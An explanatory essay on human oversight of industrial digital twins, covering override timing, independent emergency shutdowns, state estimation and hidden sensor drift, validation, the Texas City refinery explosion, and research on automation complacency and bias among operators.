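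Suppliers advertise a wider role for such software. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control (2026)*, which MIT Technology Review's custom content arm produced with the industrial software company AVEVA, promotes "living digital twins" as a step towards synchronising whole industries. It is better evidence of what AVEVA hopes to sell than of how any plant divides decisions between the twin and the operator.

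### When an override comes too late

An operator who supervises an acting twin needs a way to override it. The override is useful only if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{authorize}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{effect}}<t_{\text{available}}.$$

In a hypothetical chemical reactor that should stay at 80 °C, the reaction gives off heat and a digital twin controls the cooling. The twin underestimates the heat and turns the cooling down. The temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, and an alarm sounds at 88 °C. Above 100 °C, even full cooling cannot bring the temperature back down, because the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

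| Minutes after the alarm | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 °C | The alarm sounds |
| 1 | 89 °C | The operator notices it |
| 4 | 92 °C | The operator finds that the twin has reduced the cooling |
| 9 | 97 °C | A second thermometer confirms that the heat is real |
| 11 | 99 °C | A supervisor approves the switch to manual |
| 12 | 100 °C | The operator opens the cooling valve fully |
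| 16 | above 100 °C | The extra cooling takes effect |

The operator has every permission the job requires, and the company could truthfully tell a later inquiry that a human had been able to override the twin at any time. But even though the operator makes no mistake, the response takes 16 minutes and the process allows only 12. A real runaway accelerates, so the operator would have even less time.

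Faster communication would hardly help. Nordqvist (2026), in *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test*, describes a bottling system that researchers at two Ecuadorian universities connected to a virtual copy, in a study published in the International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology in September 2026. An operator's request, the machine's response and the updated picture together took an average of 302 milliseconds. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) reports that operating machines remotely through the cloud took 431 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds, with an average of 563 milliseconds. These times exclude the operator's thinking, and even the longest is under a third of one percent of the twelve minutes at the reactor.

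The Ecuadorian team completed 99 of 100 command cycles. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could still be 5%, which would be too high for an emergency command. The test measured whether commands got through, not whether an operator could have worked out in time which command to send.

Displays and equipment can cause more delay than the network. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin (2026)*, about the twin of a research reactor, sets a limit of one second for information to get from the reactor to its operator, including the time for computing and drawing. Numbers and alerts appear almost at once, but three-dimensional maps of temperature or neutrons can cause a significant delay. At a maple syrup plant in Quebec, *Sugar Shack 4.0 (2025)* found that messages took negligible time to travel, and that the time to complete a command depended on how long the motorized equipment took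 to move.

Most of the time that could be saved is in diagnosis and authorization. An alarm at 84 °C would give the operator 16 minutes instead of 12, which is still not enough because the response takes the full 16. Approving the switch to manual in advance would save two minutes. Letting the operator cool first and diagnose later would save the most, since noticing the alarm, opening the valve and waiting for the effect takes six minutes.

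That works only if engineers have found an action that is safe whatever the cause. Extra cooling often is, though it slows or spoils the batch. But in some processes, cooling lets unreacted ingredients build up, and they can react all at once when the temperature recovers. In those processes, the safe first step may be to stop adding ingredients. Someone has to settle this before the shift, because twelve minutes is too little time to work it out.

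### Why the emergency shutdown stays separate

Plants install an emergency shutdown system for processes that can change faster than any operator can respond. As soon as the temperature in the imaginary reactor reaches 95 °C, the system might stop the feed and inject a chemical that stops the reaction. That would happen seven minutes after the alarm, while the operator is still comparing thermometers.

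Engineers keep such a system independent of the twin, with its own sensors, its own simple logic and its own valves. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose the twin makes a dangerous error once in ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred when the plant needs it. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen together at a rate of

$$0.1\times 0.01=0.001\ \text{per year},$$

or once in a thousand years. Now suppose that to save money the two share a thermometer, and that one in ten of the twin's dangerous errors occurs because this thermometer reads too low. In those cases the shutdown sees a normal temperature as well and does nothing. The rate becomes

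$$0.1\times(0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 1)\approx 0.011\ \text{per year},$$

about once in 92 years. One shared instrument has made the accident eleven times as likely, although the twin and the shutdown are each as reliable as before.

A shutdown system should stay the same from one test to the next. A technician can test it by feeding it a false reading of 95 °C and checking whether the valves move. A twin that retrains every night changes slightly each time, so yesterday's test is a less reliable guide to how it will behave today.

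It is safer if the twin can warn or stop the process earlier but can never block the shutdown. A veto could prevent some needless shutdowns, which ruin batches, because the twin might recognize that a reading of 95 °C comes from a failing thermometer. But it would also bring back the shared failure, since the error that turned down the cooling could make a real alarm look false. The bottling test used a milder form of this separation, in which operators sent requests through the twin and the industrial controller kept authority over the machinery.

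### Learning from the operator's answer

Shahab and colleagues want twins and operators to work together, with a clear division of "who does what with what information". They call this collaborative intelligence. For example, the system might detect unexpected cell growth and suggest a response, and the operator would decide whether to change the nutrients or the conditions. The twin can also learn from these exchanges. After it proposes a feed rate and the operator accepts, edits or rejects it, the twin uses the difference between the forecast and the cells' actual response to correct its model.

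Two kinds of information come back to the twin in this loop, and it is easy to mix them up. The cells' response is a measurement. The operator's answer is an opinion, and its value depends on how selective the operator is. If a share $p$ of the twin's proposals is right, then the chance that an accepted proposal is right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b},$$

where $a$ is the share of right proposals that the operator accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Let nine in ten proposals be right. An operator who accepts 98% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones raises the figure from 90% to 98%, so an acceptance is useful evidence. An operator who accepts 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones raises it to 91%. If the twin counts both operators' approvals as confirmation, the busy or deferential one will make it far more confident without making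 it any more accurate.

The measured response does not fully solve the problem either. If the night operator had accepted the twin's proposal to cut the feed by a fifth, lactate would have fallen and the twin would have recorded a success. But its data would have included the pump's false counter readings, so the retrained model would overestimate how much lactate the cells make from each gram of glucose. Each step would appear to improve the model, but after someone replaced the pump, it would recommend too little feed for the cells.

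Agreement between operators and the twin also removes the comparisons a model needs. If every operator cuts the feed whenever the twin proposes it, the records contain no nights when lactate was high and the feed stayed the same. The model then has no data to distinguish a cut that helped from lactate that would have fallen anyway. The self-driving bioreactors had less of this problem because the software varied its settings widely and the team ran other tanks without the software.

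The National Academies warn that designers who collect feedback from operators must allow for fatigue and human bias. They mention asking people to compare two or three options as an alternative to scoring each one. At the bioreactor, the twin could sometimes prompt the operator to enter a feed rate before showing its own proposal, which would show how often the two agree independently. This takes time, so it should be done during quiet hours rather than during an alarm.

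It also helps to log the operator's reason for each answer. If the log stored only "rejected" for the night of the faulty pump, the model would learn that a lower feed was wrong, even though the cells were getting too much. With a short list of reasons next to the button (faulty equipment, doubtful reading, wrong forecast, other), an engineer could keep that night out of the training data until someone had corrected the feed record.

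## How a twin goes wrong and whether the operator can tell

Correcting the feed record helps the twin the next time it retrains. During the shift, the twin has only the incoming readings, and it blends each one with its own prediction before the operator sees the result. The blending method largely determines which faults an operator can notice.

### How the twin follows the plant

Engineers call the method state estimation. The twin predicts the next reading from its equations, subtracts the prediction from what the instrument reads to get the residual, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of that residual:

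$$\text{new estimate}=\text{prediction}+K\times(\text{reading}-\text{prediction}).$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the residual that is added to the twin's prediction. A gain of 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a gain of 1 replaces it with the instrument's reading. On the night of the faulty pump, the twin predicted 1.5 grams of lactate per liter and the probe read 2.4, so the residual was 0.9. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is $1.5+0.3\times0.9=1.77$, and the twin starts its next prediction from that value.

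The Kalman filter, a standard method of this kind, sets the gain from two uncertainties. If the prediction is typically off by 0.2 and the probe by 0.3, then

$$K=\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.3^2}\approx0.31.$$

The less reliable the probe, the less the twin adjusts its estimate towards the probe's reading. The National Academies consider filters related to this one a natural choice for digital twins, because data arrive continually and both the data and the model contain errors.

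The same two numbers give the normal size of a residual, $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}\approx0.36$. A residual of 0.9 is two and a half times that. If the errors follow a bell curve, one this large occurs by chance about once in 80 readings, or every three or four days if the twin updates hourly. A single large residual is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but a gap that has grown for three hours is hard to explain by chance.

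A residual shows that the model and the instrument disagree, but not which is wrong. That night, the error was in the pump's counter, which the twin used as an input, and the equations and the probe were both fine.

### How faults look from the control room

A dead sensor is the easiest fault to spot. If the lactate reading drops to zero, the residual jumps, and no living culture loses all its lactate in a minute. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is harder to notice, but real readings jitter a little, so a perfectly flat line should make an operator suspicious.

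Some software protects the estimate by discarding any reading too far from the prediction. With a cutoff at three times the normal spread, about 1.1 grams per liter, the twin would discard the dead probe's reading, but it would also discard a correct reading of 2.7 if the lactate really had shot up. Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, list the need for methods that reject false outliers but keep real, rare events as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the operator at least needs to know when the twin has rejected a reading.

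As equipment gradually wears, the residual drifts in one direction, often too slowly for anyone to notice in one shift. For example, scale may build up in a cooling jacket, so that the same flow of water removes less heat. A twin that re-estimates its own parameters will lower its estimate of heat transfer, and the residual will shrink again. Engineers usually want this because it keeps the forecasts accurate, but the operator loses a sign of wear unless the screen also shows the parameter. If the heat-transfer estimate has fallen by a fifth in two months, the jacket probably needs cleaning.

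A soft sensor estimates a quantity that no instrument measures directly, so there is no reading to compare with the estimate and no residual. Suppose the twin estimates the number of living cells from the oxygen they use. Each liter of culture takes up 4 units of oxygen an hour, and the model assumes 0.2 units per billion cells, so the screen shows 20 billion cells per liter. If the cells have started using 0.25 units per billion, there are only 16 billion, and a feed rate based on the estimate is 25% too high. The trend on the screen still looks smooth, so the operator can't see the error until someone counts the cells in a sample.

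Late data can make a correct estimate wrong. If lactate is rising by 0.1 grams per liter an hour, a laboratory result that arrives six hours after sampling will be about 0.6 grams per liter below the current value. Software that records the result under its arrival time will lower a good estimate. When the laboratory result and the twin disagree, the operator will probably believe the laboratory, which is usually right. The operator can detect the mistake only from the time on the sample label. The National Academies note that Kalman-type methods can handle readings taken at different times inconsistently. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) also warns that lost or badly synchronized data can lead to wrong outputs and endanger safety.

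### When the model absorbs a bad reading

The hardest errors to detect leave the residual small. Suppose lactate stays at 1.5 grams per liter, but a film building up on the optical probe raises the probe's reading by 0.02 grams per liter each hour. The twin updates its estimate hourly with a gain of 0.3. For simplicity, assume it predicts that lactate will stay at the latest estimate.

| Hours | True lactate | Probe reading | Twin's estimate | Residual |
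|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| 48 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 0.07 |

The residual settles at the hourly drift divided by the gain, $0.02/0.3\approx0.07$, far below the normal spread of 0.36. After two days the estimate is wrong by 0.91, about the same as the gap that set off the alarm on the night of the faulty pump. This time no alarm sounds, and the twin may recommend less feed for healthy cells.

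If the probe's reading had jumped by that much at once, the residual would have been obvious. Because the film builds slowly, each correction moves the estimate far enough for the next reading to look normal. If the twin also re-estimates how fast the cells make lactate, it will treat the drift as a real trend, and even the residual of 0.07 will disappear.

The operator cannot tell from the twin's stated uncertainty whether the probe is wrong, because in the standard Kalman filter, how much a reading reduces the uncertainty depends on the gain and not on the residual. Here one reading reduces it from 0.2 to about 0.17, whether the probe is right or wrong.

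A lower gain would make the drift easier to see. At 0.05, the residual would reach 0.37 after two days, and an operator might notice that it was always positive. But the twin would also follow real changes more slowly, taking about 14 hours to make up half of a jump in lactate, compared with two hours at a gain of 0.3.

Engineers can also run a second copy of the model that never receives corrections. In this example, the copy would still predict 1.5 after two days, so the drift would be easy to see. But an uncorrected model accumulates errors of its own, so a gap between the two copies is only a reason to investigate. The operator can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the probe, such as the alkali use that confirmed the high lactate on the night of the faulty pump. If alkali use hasn't risen this time, the probe is more likely to be at fault, and a laboratory sample would show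 whether it is.

### Outside the training data

A twin can also fail because the process has entered conditions that its model has never covered. Shahab and colleagues summarize an antibody study in which models were trained on runs that produced less than 580 milligrams per liter and tested on runs that produced more. The error of the purely data-driven models rose by 50% to 80%, while the error of a hybrid that combined neural networks with equations for the conservation of mass rose by no more than 10%.

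The mass-balance equations probably explain much of the difference. Any glucose the cells consume leaves the liquid, however much antibody they make, whereas a statistical pattern may hold only over the range of data it was learned from. But the study tested only one kind of unfamiliar condition, a more productive run. The learned part of a hybrid model can still fail if the cells start to behave differently, and the equations don't specify how a contaminated culture will grow.

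Willcox and Segundo similarly say that a twin can rely mainly on data if it has plenty and the decisions stay within the conditions the data cover. If the twin has to predict far beyond those conditions, they say a mathematical model should form its core.

Extrapolation can look like normal running from the control room. Each new reading corrects the twin's current estimate, so the latest residual may be small even if the three-day forecast, which determines the feed, is poor. Operators can catch this by comparing today's readings with the forecast the twin made three days ago. Software can also warn them when a measurement leaves the range in the training data. Checking each measurement separately isn't enough, though, because a temperature and an acidity may each be within its range but never have occurred together in the training data.

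### Why one validation is not enough

Before a plant relies on a twin, engineers should test it in several ways. The National Academies use definitions from an earlier report on computer models:

- Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. At the bioreactor, an engineer might give the software a case with a known answer and compare the results.
- Validation measures how well the model represents reality for its intended use, for example by comparing its forecasts with batches it has not seen.
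- Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be and how much each source of error contributes.

A program can pass verification by correctly solving the wrong equations. Validation can also mislead if the test data are not independent of the training data. Shahab and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of some earlier models of antibody sugar groups partly to this mistake. A newer neural network did much better, with a median error of 9.1%, but Braatz helped develop it and is not a neutral judge.

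Even a sound validation applies only to a particular model, plant, set of instruments and use. Someone may replace the optical probe or change the supplier of the nutrients. The twin may retrain overnight. Managers may start setting the feed with a model that engineers tested for scheduling harvests. The National Academies therefore want verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to continue for as long as the twin is in use. They also want the twin to notify users of every update and how it changed the test results. Without this notice, an operator who returns from four days off may be using a different model behind the same screen. Similarly, Lam and colleagues note that the behavior of models that learn continuously may change without anyone noticing.

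This standard is hard to meet. Willcox and Segundo write that continual testing is not yet computationally feasible for twins that update in real time. Willcox chaired the National Academies committee, so the criticism comes from an insider. The problem is probably worst for very large simulations, and a plant can run simpler checks now. It can keep the model's parameters fixed between scheduled updates and test each new version on past batches, including some with known faults, before operators use it.

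Another check is to count how often readings fall inside the twin's predicted ranges. If it gives 90% ranges, about 90 of the last 100 readings should have fallen inside them. If only 70 did, the ranges are too narrow. But the twin with the drifting probe would pass, because its predictions stay close to the bad readings. The test needs measurements that the twin has not used, such as held-back laboratory samples.

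The fast approximations that replace detailed models are harder to validate. The National Academies say they must be accurate for the decisions the twin might be used to evaluate as well as for the states of the process. An approximation built only from data on normal feed rates may be badly wrong at an unusual rate that an operator tries in an emergency.

### Texas City: a level that seemed to fall

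On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The equipment involved had no digital twin. The operator relied on ordinary instruments and a computerized control system, and the accident is a well-documented case of a plausible reading that was badly wrong. The account below follows the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

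Workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. During startups, operators usually filled the tower almost to the top of that span, well above the level in the written procedure, because they expected the level to drop later. The night shift had already filled it to about 13 feet, above the gauge's range.

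Shortly before ten the next morning, the day operator resumed pumping liquid in with the outlet valve closed, apparently because of a misunderstanding about where the product should go. Over the next three hours the gauge reading fell from 97% to 78%, which indicated a level of about 7.9 feet. Investigators later calculated that the liquid had reached 158 feet. It then spilled over the top, escaped from a vent stack and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited.

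The gauge worked by measuring the force on an object hanging in the liquid. CCPS's *Instrumentation* (2007), a safety bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored group, explains that once liquid covered the object completely, the gauge responded only to the liquid's density and not to any further rise in level. As the tower heated up, the liquid became less dense and the reading fell. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that technicians had probably calibrated the gauge for a liquid of a different density.

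The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed, so the reading made sense. A separate high-level alarm was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm the reading. Workers could have seen the level through a sight glass, but it had been too dirty to use for years.

The best remaining clue was the difference between the flows into and out of the tower. The control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving, though little or nothing was actually leaving. But it showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

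### What a mass balance would have revealed

A mass balance compares what goes in with what comes out. The following numbers are illustrative, though similar in scale to the real ones. Suppose a tower holds 1,000 gallons per foot of height, 35,000 gallons enter each hour, and the meter shows 5,000 leaving. In three hours the tower gains

$$(35{,}000-5{,}000)\times3=90{,}000\ \text{gallons},$$

so the liquid should rise by about 90 feet. Meanwhile, the gauge shows that it has fallen by one foot. For the gauge to be right, the inflow meter would have to be reading more than seven times too high. Most of this discrepancy appears early: after 20 minutes, the balance already predicts a rise of 10 feet.

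The outflow reading in this example is false, as it was at Texas City, but too small to hide the problem. If nothing is leaving, the level rises 105 feet. Heating also expands the liquid, so the real level would be even higher.

An operator might attribute part of the imbalance to liquid filling the pipes and other equipment during a startup. The day operator at Texas City did not know that the night shift had already filled them. Filling them could plausibly account for the first few thousand gallons but not for 90,000.

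A mass balance also fails if the flow meters are wrong enough. In 1994, at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators pumped liquid into a tower for hours with its outlet shut, while instruments gave false information about the level, the outlet valve and the outflow. British regulators recommended that control systems show a mass balance where appropriate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP equip its distillation towers with a similar display, multiple level indicators and automatic controls. A pressure gauge near the bottom of a tower can provide another check, because a taller column of liquid exerts more pressure.

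A digital twin with the flow balance in its equations could have raised the alarm at Texas City, because its predicted level would have risen while the measured level fell. But if engineers had allowed the twin to adjust an unmetered outflow, it could have accounted for the missing liquid as a leak of about 30,000 gallons an hour and kept the difference between the predicted and measured levels small. We cannot tell from the accident which of these a real twin would have done, how often twins fail in this way, or whether the operator would have believed a warning.

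Better calculations would not have dealt with the other causes either. Supervisors knew the level gauge needed repair but postponed the work until after the startup. The operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The Board traced many of the failures to budget cuts and poor oversight by BP's executives. That December, another tower overfilled while its outlet was closed at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Its newly installed level transmitter had failed, and the pressure indicators that could have exposed the error were not working.

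## Over-reliance when the twin is usually right

Better instruments and models make a twin's errors rarer, and people are bad at watching for rare errors. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, and then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge thought this would fail because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

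Taking over is hard because the operator has little recent practice and lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to start without that preparation.

Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions if the computer weighed more factors, faster, than the person could. An operator can still catch some errors when working with a digital twin. The night operator at the bioreactor could not have redone the growth forecast by hand, but found the faulty pump by comparing a scale with a counter, which required no knowledge of the twin's equations.

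### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following the system's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

An operator at the bioreactor who no longer looks at the feed scale is complacent, even on nights when the pump works. Accepting the twin's advice to cut the feed, and so leaving the faulty pump running, is an error of commission. Overlooking hours of extra alkali because no alarm has sounded is an error of omission.

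Complacency often leads to automation bias, but an operator can also look at every relevant reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis. A reminder to check the readings would not help that operator.

### When checking less makes sense

Suppose a twin misses 1% of faults and an operator working alone misses 10%. If the operator checks every time, and the two tend to miss different faults, then both miss the same fault in

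$$0.01\times0.10=0.001,$$

or 0.1% of cases. The operator catches nine out of ten of the faults the twin misses. If the operator checks only one time in ten, the share that both miss is

$$0.01\times(0.1\times0.1+0.9\times1)=0.0091,$$

or 0.91%. Out of 10,000 faults, the twin alone would miss 100, and the twin with this operator would miss 91. The plant has two safeguards on paper, but the second one does very little.

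Skipping checks can be reasonable from the operator's point of view, even though it looks careless in this calculation. The twin misses one fault in a hundred. If the bioreactor has a fault every ten days, an operator who compares the twin with the raw readings every hour makes 24,000 comparisons for each fault the twin misses. An operator who works 200 twelve-hour shifts a year would make these checks for ten years, on average, before encountering a missed fault.

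If each comparison takes five minutes, 24,000 of them take 2,000 hours. At $50 an hour, the company pays $100,000 for a 90% chance of catching one fault. That is more than an ordinary deviation costs in a drug plant, but much less than the most expensive lost batches cost. Checking selectively therefore makes sense if the operator can tell when a check is most likely to matter. In an emergency, every minute spent confirming a correct diagnosis also delays the response.

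Operators get almost no feedback on whether they are checking enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that each piece of correct advice raises trust and makes the next check seem less necessary. Because the aid is usually right, skipping that check rarely has bad consequences, and the habit grows. An operator who checks too little may have the same record for years as one who checks the right amount.

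### Looking without seeing

Competing tasks make complacency worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The software's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

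After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whether or not the reliability was constant. This suggests that complacency is partly a way of dividing attention among several jobs, so an operator with six bioreactors may be more prone to it than one with a single bioreactor. The sessions were too short to show whether a person with no other task could keep monitoring well for a whole shift.

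Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS, a simulation that more closely resembles a plant control room. It simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, with automatic control of oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm sounds, and the participant has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so the researchers could record exactly what each person checked.

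In their first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for half a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. One group of 14 always diagnosed faults unaided. The other three groups had an aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. For one group it only gave a diagnosis, for another it also recommended actions, and for the third it also carried out actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers warned these groups that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

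Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students with an aid still looked at about 93% of the readings they needed during normal use, so they had not simply stopped checking. Of the 18 who went wrong, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, while the others kept to their usual speed.

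The researchers suspected that these 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 88, 11 had accepted the diagnosis, five of them after opening all the readings needed to check it. Only one of those five could report the contradiction between the readings and the diagnosis. Three said that a flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower than normal.

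So a person's check may not be independent of the advice. In the first experiment, the same fault misled 7% of the people without an aid and 43% of those with one, even though the operators had opened most of the readings. If a twin gives a wrong diagnosis 1% of the time, independent checks with a 7% error rate would miss a wrong diagnosis in 0.07% of cases. At 43%, they would miss one in 0.43% of cases, about six times as many. These figures come from one fault and a few dozen students, but they show why an audit of which screens an operator opened is weak evidence that anyone checked the twin.

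The students were still better off with the aid. They misdiagnosed about 9% of ordinary faults without it during the same blocks, and almost none with it. The aid's one wrong diagnosis misled 43% of them, which adds an error rate of about 2% when averaged over all 19 diagnoses. At these rates, the aid would have to be wrong more than a fifth of the time ($0.09/0.43\approx0.21$) before people did better without it. This assumes that all errors are equally serious, which would be wrong if the aid tended to fail in unfamiliar and dangerous situations.

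### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Some researchers expect that as an aid takes over more of the work, people perform better and have less to do while it functions, but cope worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. Three of its four authors defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation.

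The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study from least to most automated. More automation went with better routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worse performance after people had to take over (−0.34). Performance after a takeover seemed to suffer most when an aid went from analyzing a situation to choosing the action. This would be a reason to prefer a twin that displays its findings over one that recommends a feed rate, but only two of the studies behind that comparison, including the first AutoCAMS experiment, seem to have measured performance after a takeover.

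The AutoCAMS results are mixed. In the last block, after the aids were removed, students who had carried out the repairs themselves controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs for them did slightly worse. But the amount of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis: six of 14 with a diagnosis only, seven with recommendations, and five with the most automated aid.

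Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict performance in real plants, and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their test of the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. According to Wickens and colleagues, crews ran test procedures either manually or with one of three levels of computer support, and then a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and their measured situation awareness improved.

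Wickens and colleagues raise several objections, the most important being that the valve failed but the support system did not. A working aid might well help people deal with broken equipment, but that is weak evidence about what happens when the aid itself is wrong. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and recovery. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference. Finally, the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

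The critics are defending their own model, but their first objection is right, given the facts they describe. If the feed pump breaks and the twin correctly detects it, the nuclear study is the better guide, because it used experienced operators and a realistic plant. If the twin wrongly attributes the pump's error to the cells, AutoCAMS is more relevant, even though it tested students on a simulated space capsule. Wickens and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex plants.

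Since then, the two sides have argued about what should count as an automation failure in an experiment. Writers on factory automation do not always mention this dispute. For example, in a paper on putting workers at the center of industry, Johnson (2025) cites the meta-analysis as evidence of "clear trade-offs".

Recent experiments have turned to robot supervision and AI advice, including in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 staff and doctoral students watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once in each tunnel by marking a place for it to go. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people who knew more about robots, who waited until the robot was closer to getting stuck.

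Familiarity probably made the experienced users more willing to let the robot try to recover on its own. That fits the older finding that people check a system less as they come to trust it, but it isn't evidence of over-reliance, because waiting is sensible if the robot often recovers and a delay does little harm. Waiting would be dangerous at the overheating reactor, where the operator had twelve minutes. The study had only five experienced users, and the robot got stuck in every tunnel, so the results could not show how people behave after a system has performed correctly for months.

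### Ways to keep operators checking

The simplest remedy is for the plant to pick some of the twin's outputs at random and require the operator to compare them with evidence from outside the twin. Checking a random tenth of the outputs finds at most a tenth of the twin's misses, as calculated earlier. The operator can do better by also checking when errors are most likely, such as during start-up, after someone replaces a probe, or after the twin retrains. If half of the twin's misses occur in a tenth of the hours, checking only those hours reduces the combined miss rate from 1% to 0.55%, compared with 0.91% for the same amount of random checking. A few random checks are still useful, because the engineers may be wrong about when the twin fails.

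The check should also require some thought. Bainbridge's remark about logs also applies to a checkbox labelled "readings verified". In the second AutoCAMS experiment, almost everyone who caught the wrong diagnosis could say afterwards what the readings had been, while most of those who had looked at the readings but missed the error could not. A plant could therefore have the operator answer "Is the feed tank losing weight faster than the pump's counter indicates?" and enter both numbers. This would not guarantee attention, but the question would be harder to answer without noticing the problem.

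There is better evidence for letting people experience failures. Half the students in the second AutoCAMS experiment received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis later, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. The students who had seen the early error slowly regained trust as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing one wrong diagnosis would protect an operator from over-reliance for a year.

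People may learn only a narrow lesson from an aid's failures. In the 2008 paper *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told 24 engineering students that a diagnostic aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The groups were nearly equal at the second miss, because by then everyone had experienced one.

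But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results suggest that operators should practice with each important way a twin can fail, because someone who has seen a dead probe may still be fooled by one that drifts.

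Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This objection applies more strongly to planting faults during production than during training. An operator might respond to a planted fault by adjusting a healthy culture's feed, or dismiss a real fault as another test. A safer method is to replay an old batch on a training screen, alter one reading, and see whether the operator notices the change.

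Having operators enter their own answer before they see the twin's might protect them from wrong advice, and it also measures how often the two agree. The AutoCAMS students who worked unaided did much better than the aided students on the fault that the aid got wrong, so hiding the advice at first might preserve some of that independence. But Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decision anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

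A second problem arises once the operator and the twin disagree. Suppose the twin's diagnoses are wrong 1% of the time and the operator's 10%, independently. Leaving aside the rare cases where both are wrong, the share of disagreements in which the twin is right is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.10}{0.99\times0.10+0.01\times0.90}\approx0.92.$$

When an operator disagrees with a twin that is usually right, sticking to their own first answer will usually be a mistake, but always deferring to the twin makes their oversight useless. The disagreement is useful only if it prompts the operator to seek a third piece of evidence, such as a reading from a second probe or a laboratory sample.

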